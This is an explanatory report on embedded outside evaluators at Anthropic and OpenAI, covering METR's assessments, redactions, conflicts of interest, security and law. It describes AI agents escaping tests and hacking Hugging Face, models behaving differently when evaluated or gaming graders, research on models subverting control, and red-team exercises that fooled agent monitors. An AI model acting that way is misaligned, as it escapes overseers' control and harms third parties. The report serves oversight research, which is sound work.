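In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal and answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority over the company except what Anthropic can revoke. The last objection does the most damage to the comparison with banking, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't remove the supervisor.

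Gyges goes further and suggests that the plan is so inadequate that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems too harsh, because Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so ending it after an unwelcome finding would attract attention, and METR could publish in the meantime. But METR is there by invitation and can only embarrass Anthropic, not give it orders as a supervisor could.

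Sam Altman responded to Amodei on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it described as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could partner with an evaluator without giving it a desk or the access an employee has.

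### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead work on evaluating and red teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

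Next, Anthropic started to give METR's team employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company and who understood how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to have the aims its trainers want.

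The METR team has six people. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company gave them hardware and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from three days earlier, gives the clearest account of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project. The table compares the terms of these projects with those at Anthropic, where METR had been working on a first assessment since August. Some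 details of that assessment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside organisations | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access; METR's first assessment took 11 weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | METR: close to that of Anthropic's own risk team since October; in the first assessment, Anthropic could decline requests | Transluce: a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
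| Choice of questions | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Each pilot has an agreed subject |
| Talks with employees | METR held about 15 interviews | OpenAI's protocols cover discussions with employees |
| Redaction | In the first assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

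Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The difference matters most when the evaluator does not know what to look for. An employee can browse records and come across a problem, but Transluce has to ask for additional material, so it must first suspect that the material exists. Before the Hugging Face attack, the important evidence was in alerts about a software store and a message board that no outsider had heard of.

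Transluce negotiated a partial remedy, under which it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had recommended that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, and this disclosure will let readers do the same.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived OpenAI's staff, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model, and OpenAI let METR publish a detailed report about them. OpenAI could make similar exceptions in the pilots, but it isn't required to.

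OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on site, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Any company would want these checks before giving outsiders access to confidential information, but it could also use them to keep out a difficult critic. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or go directly to the committee.

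OpenAI's protocols cover conversations with employees under the same heading as attestation, which in auditing means a formal statement that something is true. They also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Clear rules on what employees may say would be valuable because the October dismissals left it unclear how freely a researcher could talk to METR.

### What OpenAI's evaluators will examine

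Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning credit without doing the task as intended) to see whether they capture how the models really behave. This is mainly what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, because OpenAI has already done the testing, but Transluce can also run some of its own tools and tests on the models.

Apollo will send six people to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them, or to align and control their successors. It divides the problem into four questions:

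- Does training reward models for subversion?
- Can tests bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI's own staff use the models?
- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

The question about training addresses an important gap in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training, but METR could not examine this under its agreement. The question about detection matters for almost every reassurance METR has given about current models, because they relied heavily on reading the models' reasoning.

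Apollo has worked with OpenAI on these problems before. They tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and showed that models behave differently when they are aware that they are being evaluated or overseen. They also found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over a user's instructions. Apollo therefore knows where to look, but it will be judging a company whose methods it has helped to study. Evaluators new to the subject might be harder on OpenAI but would probably take longer to find anything.

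The pilots had an unenthusiastic reception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted Altman's promise of "employee level" access with a programme that appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. However, he wrote that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought this claim was plausible, but feared that the company was retreating to the Accord's weaker promises.

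OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and there are good reasons to begin with limited access. It was admitting four organisations at once, and a leak in the first month could have ended the experiment. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. The terms announced in November do not fulfil Altman's promise, though he may still keep it. Transluce's six weeks were due to start only in early December.

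Google DeepMind gave outsiders some access to its internal models in February and March 2026, when Google took part in METR's trial. METR's list of individual model evaluations, which runs from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, includes no model from Google. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, but he could commit only his own company.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

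METR published the first large result of the work at Anthropic on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI systems help a company build better ones, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than its testers expect, and outsiders who watch only public releases may fall further behind what the company has. In its recommendations on loss of control, METR lists this acceleration as one of three subjects on which the public needs more evidence. The others are what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether its agents could get away with serious harm.

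The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Amodei made his pledge. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR did not run the unreleased models or ask to, and it accepted no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the access was better than METR had expected.

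Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. They were very uncertain about the figure.

| Basis | Rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
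| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using a method Epoch AI designed. A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty.

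The starting point may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. But METR also had scores for new models that Anthropic had not released, and these made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who saw only public models could argue that Anthropic had made one unusually large step, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. If he is right, no outsider could have settled the matter without private data.

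METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure. Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view.

The overall speedup in research is different from the speedup caused by AI. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same 80% share, the effect of AI is about 1.2 times if the overall rate is 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 times if it is 3 times the old one. This calculation ignores any help that AI already gave in the earlier period, so its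 true effect is probably somewhat larger.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave this little weight. Even if the figure is accurate, overall progress could be only twice as fast. If hands-on work takes up 55% of a research project and becomes 12 times faster, while the remaining 45%, such as waiting for a training run, takes as long as before, the whole project would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

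One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI's help they were now trying far more of them. That should lead to some discoveries they would otherwise have missed, though many of the extra experiments were probably among the less promising ones.

### The review of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the argument Anthropic had made in August about these risks. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

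These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, but they still amount to a disagreement with the company about whether the warning should have been given. In May, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. By November, METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other data.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic also said it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

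According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

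The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic warned readers that it was unsure. But somebody who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would naturally assume the figure was well below 2, when the company's best estimate was very close to 2. This is a mild case of the softened findings that the worked example near the start allowed for.

Anthropic's staff had done the analysis and written down their doubts, so another team of testers would have added little. METR contributed by reading both versions and telling the public how they differed. On the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed, METR's work comes close to AAL-2, the level at which an auditor should catch selective reporting. But METR had the private version only because Anthropic handed it over, and a company set on deceiving its evaluators would have softened that version too.

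### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both documents. In the assessment of research speed, METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The benchmark index takes up much of the public document partly because METR could discuss it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, from which readers might have learned whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

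In October, METR had set out principles for such cases, which allowed it to disclose whether a company had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the secret information.

This is better than the terms of METR's trial in the spring, when METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Anthropic gave up control over METR's conclusions when it agreed to have no veto, but it still controls much of what readers can see of the reasons for them. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

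Redaction matters more for some kinds of evidence than for others. If METR counts the agents in a set of secret logs, readers who trust it to count lose little by not seeing the logs. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The METR team also didn't fully agree among themselves. When competent people disagree about the evidence, a summary of what most of them concluded is a poor substitute for seeing it.

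Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Amodei had called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and publishing a guide to doing this faster would speed the industry up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

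Other people could read the full text in confidence. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get a report at all, but he supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge whether the missing evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether the company needed to hide so much of it. Unlike METR, they wouldn't depend on an invitation from Anthropic, and they could demand more evidence. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would have a second opinion.

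### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had questioned the enthusiasm for verification some weeks before the redactions became an issue. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she said that outside groups could usefully check companies' promises and safety arguments, but worried that people were putting "the cart before the horse".

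Cotra argued that the study of loss-of-control risk lacks settled rules like those that let an accountant verify a company's income and debts. Companies do not make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests. It is also hard to estimate the risk confidently, even over the next few months.

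An evaluator that declares a company safe in these conditions is mostly reporting its own opinion. Cotra therefore wanted companies to publish the evidence itself, because researchers can't develop standards while they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't examine. On this view, a published experiment with an uncertain result may be worth more than a confident verdict from an evaluator working inside the company, since other researchers can find the experiment's mistakes and design a better one.

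The November assessment supports Cotra's argument. No settled method existed for what METR and Anthropic were trying to measure, and the public could see only some of the data. Outsiders can challenge how METR used the benchmark index, but not how it weighed the evidence it found more persuasive. Cotra read the published report alongside Anthropic's scaling policy and concluded that AI had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's review of the August report went only as far as "plausible", though it concerned the models of mid-July.

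Companies can publish some of their internal data. Later in November, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the data gave outsiders another way to follow the pace of progress.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as the results of tests on biological weapons, and they choose what to release. Anthropic's public report in August expressed more confidence than the private version that the speed-up was below twofold. Readers could not have known this from the public report alone, and the public learned it because METR had read both versions.

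## Who pays outside evaluators, how many there are, and what the law requires

METR has raised money faster than it has hired people. In late 2025, it told its supporters that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times the total of about $15 million it had said it could use, though the commitments may cover several years. According to Gyges, METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees.

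In a 2026 statement quoted in Häggström's *The situation we are in*, Beth Barnes, who still runs METR, wrote that METR, other independent organisations and the developers' own safety teams all feel "woefully under-resourced". METR was struggling to build tests fast enough, to respond to all the developers' safety claims, and to run every evaluation that companies and governments asked for. As the head of a charity, Barnes has an obvious reason to say this. But she included the developers' own teams, and if she is right about them, in-house hiring has not closed the capacity gap either.

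Apollo started with eight people in 2023, and its pilot at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The British AI Security Institute is much bigger than METR. In 2025, it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Because taxpayers fund it, the Institute doesn't depend on donors or developers for money, though it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

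### Whether more evaluators would add checking

More evaluators would add little if they reran the in-house teams' biology questions and hacking exercises. The best evidence that they can do more comes from two short visits. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a model and attacking the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because they have to write out their reasoning, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

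In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Both companies have capable staff working on these systems, but one or two outsiders still found vulnerabilities within a month.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic was also small, taking the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 12 full-time staff. METR also wants the public to have evidence on internal incidents and on whether agents could get away with serious harm. If each of those subjects took as much work, the total would be about 36 people, which is METR's entire staff.

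Many companies can run ordinary tests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure important things, such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Firms like his could fill some of those gaps.

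People who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour and how a model might fool a test are hard to find. Many of them learned this at a frontier developer or have friends who work at one. Charities that evaluate models also have to compete for them with companies like OpenAI, which offered its head of preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity. This shortage causes many of the conflicts of interest, because an evaluator that refused to hire anyone with ties to a developer would lose much of its expertise.

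### Free credits, a billion-dollar partner and a takeover offer

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and large amounts of free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. When a thief spent about $600,000 of donated credits in spring 2026, METR took weeks to notice, partly because it was accustomed to running tests on that scale.

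Credits for testing the donor's own model are hard to object to, since testing a model requires running it, but credits for METR's other research are closer to a gift. METR could now afford to pay for at least some of the computing for that research, which would remove an easy criticism.

Anthropic said in September that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) described the sums as commitments, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic did not say it would pay its share to Accenture, and it acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation.

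Even without such a payment, the two companies do business together. Accenture earns money by helping other organisations use AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. An evaluation that made customers nervous about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. But Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks.

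On the day Anthropic announced this partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or reward it for particular findings. They also wanted funding arrangements that let evaluators publish unflattering results without fear of losing income. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business. The signatories included staff of METR and Transluce, which would face less competition if developers followed the letter, but financial auditors work under similar restrictions for good reason.

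Goodfire has ties to two rival developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Anthropic may still hold the stake. Mowshowitz describes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

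That refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but its work at OpenAI is still mainly a service to OpenAI. Its researchers will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The project mostly adds capacity, and the public shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI in the same way as METR's or Transluce's work.

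### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published his critique of METR on 16 September, days after Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier developer. He considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He thinks that standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

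Gyges adds that METR is far too small. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while METR has about 35, only a fraction of whom work directly on evaluations. He doubts that they could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Gyges first points to the free tokens, which are AI companies' main product. He then points to the charity Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded ARC, where METR began, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it.

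The lowest-ranked of Gyges's four objections is that Anthropic can remove METR's staff whenever it likes. But it seems the strongest, because METR could not solve it by hiring different people or finding other donors.

Other critics have found more ties between evaluators and developers. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation soon afterwards. METR told her that he joined after the investigation ended, though a sceptic might still ask when he and OpenAI began discussing the post. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR.

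In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps such ties across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies and the groups assessing them were similarly connected. He accepts that some donors may have given away their stakes and some former employees may have sold their shares, but thinks the overall structure would still make the public doubt the evaluators' results.

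### What can be said for METR

METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it does not fill. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to present its work as an audit or as "meaningful oversight or accountability". It called its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. Its June 2026 warning about GPT-5.6 Sol was similar. Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges thinks METR should have corrected him, and a short public correction would have been easy.

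METR's published work is also evidence of how much its ties affect it. In May 2026, it said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about automated research, and in November it revealed that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than the public one. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided both statements. This does not prove that METR never softens anything, and it has admitted weighing its relations with companies when choosing some wording. But if Gyges's argument were right, we would expect METR's record to be friendlier.

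Whether METR is too small depends on what it is expected to do. Its 35 people can choose one important claim, ask for the evidence behind it and report whether it holds up. Supervising Anthropic continuously would take many more people.

Curi also reports that the industry usually defends these ties by saying that AI research has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This explains why the ties exist, but readers still need to know about them to decide whether to trust a report.

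Under METR's policy, staff list every potential conflict of interest in a risk assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the list. This is a good test, but METR's staff judge how that person would react. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts, which would solve that problem at modest cost.

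The AI Evaluator Forum's common standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. In his second article, Bak-Coleman shows that the checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the developer, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. It misses anyone who has just left, recently finished a consulting job, or is waiting for a job offer. During METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to this question.

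Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR deserves credit for telling readers about a conflict that the standard didn't require it to list there. It would have been better still to keep the person off the assessment or ask them to postpone the talks, because a job offer is a direct financial interest and easier to avoid than an old friendship.

Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his former job, although METR had announced in a progress report that he came from OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included GPT-4o, a model whose safety report lists him as a contributor.

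Other fields have rules that evaluators could copy. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let experts with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The second rule would suit AI evaluation well because a former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's training works, which might take a newcomer months to learn, while colleagues without such ties decided what the evidence meant.

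A cooling-off period would go further by barring people from evaluating a former employer for a fixed time. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include such periods. A long one would waste expertise, because knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date within a year or two. It would make more sense to bar evaluators from taking a job at a company soon after assessing it. The evaluation would lose no expertise, and evaluators would have no reason to use it to win a job there.

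None of these rules addresses an evaluator's wish to be invited back, and Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 does not either. An evaluator who owns no shares in the company and has no friends there would still feel that pressure.

### The security cost

Every outside evaluator with sensitive access gives attackers another organisation to break into. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents from earlier that year.

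In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with an AI company, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume $600,000 of donated credits. METR's staff were used to strange error messages from large evaluations, and the account had no spending limit because the credits were free.

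In the second incident, in May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Someone warned METR that the attackers might be looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished test data, including some from sensitive models, accessible through a public website. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had used it, and believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

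METR responded by temporarily shutting down nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security, made plans to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from consultants. This is a significant expense for an organisation of about 35 people.

More evaluators would increase the risk of a serious breach. If each had a 5% chance of one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be about 19% with four evaluators (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 46% with twelve. These numbers are illustrative, but the added risk is a reason a developer might prefer a few well-protected evaluators to many small ones.

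Embedding helps here because evaluators can leave the most sensitive material on the company's computers. However, they then depend on the company for their own computers as well as for access. Developers' systems are not perfectly safe either, as OpenAI's own agents showed in July. METR's incidents are a much better argument for funding evaluators' security properly than for keeping evaluators out.

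### What the law requires

Most outside testing has been voluntary. When Curi wrote in September, the White House favoured letting the industry regulate itself. OpenAI had just proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, head of SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but depended on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

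The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside check, and the American states mostly require companies to disclose whether they had one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must an outsider check the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed | Yes, with two exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Binding; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August | Developers need not hire anyone, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
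| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No; developers disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No; it follows California's approach to disclosure |

Developers can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside testing if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

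The exception for a failed search matters a great deal because there are so few evaluators. To qualify, an evaluator must have the right expertise and adequate security, and METR's experience shows that security alone can take a lot of work. If several developers release models in the same month, some could honestly report that no suitable evaluator was available. They would give their reasons to the Commission's AI Office, but the public might never see those reasons.

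The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but in-house staff can do this. The Commission's powers matter more for verification. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts would not need the developer's invitation, so Gyges's objection about revocable access might not apply to them.

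The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

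California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. These requirements help customers and journalists question a company about its use of evaluators, but they do not give any evaluator a right of access.

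SB 53 covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers make these assessments themselves, so officials learn what the in-house team concluded but get no independent opinion on whether it was right.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The Act gives companies less time than California's law does to report serious incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. That office could become a useful place for outside evaluators to take complaints, but the Act does not require developers to give them access.

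Some legislators want to go further. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes progress on SB 813, a California bill on independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that a legal duty to hire an auditor creates immediate demand, but auditors take years to train. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the easiest firms to hire will probably be large consultancies that already do business with them.

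California also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is a slow way to check a safety claim, and it starts only after something has gone wrong. But a court can order OpenAI to hand over records, including records of how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which METR's agreement with the company did not cover.
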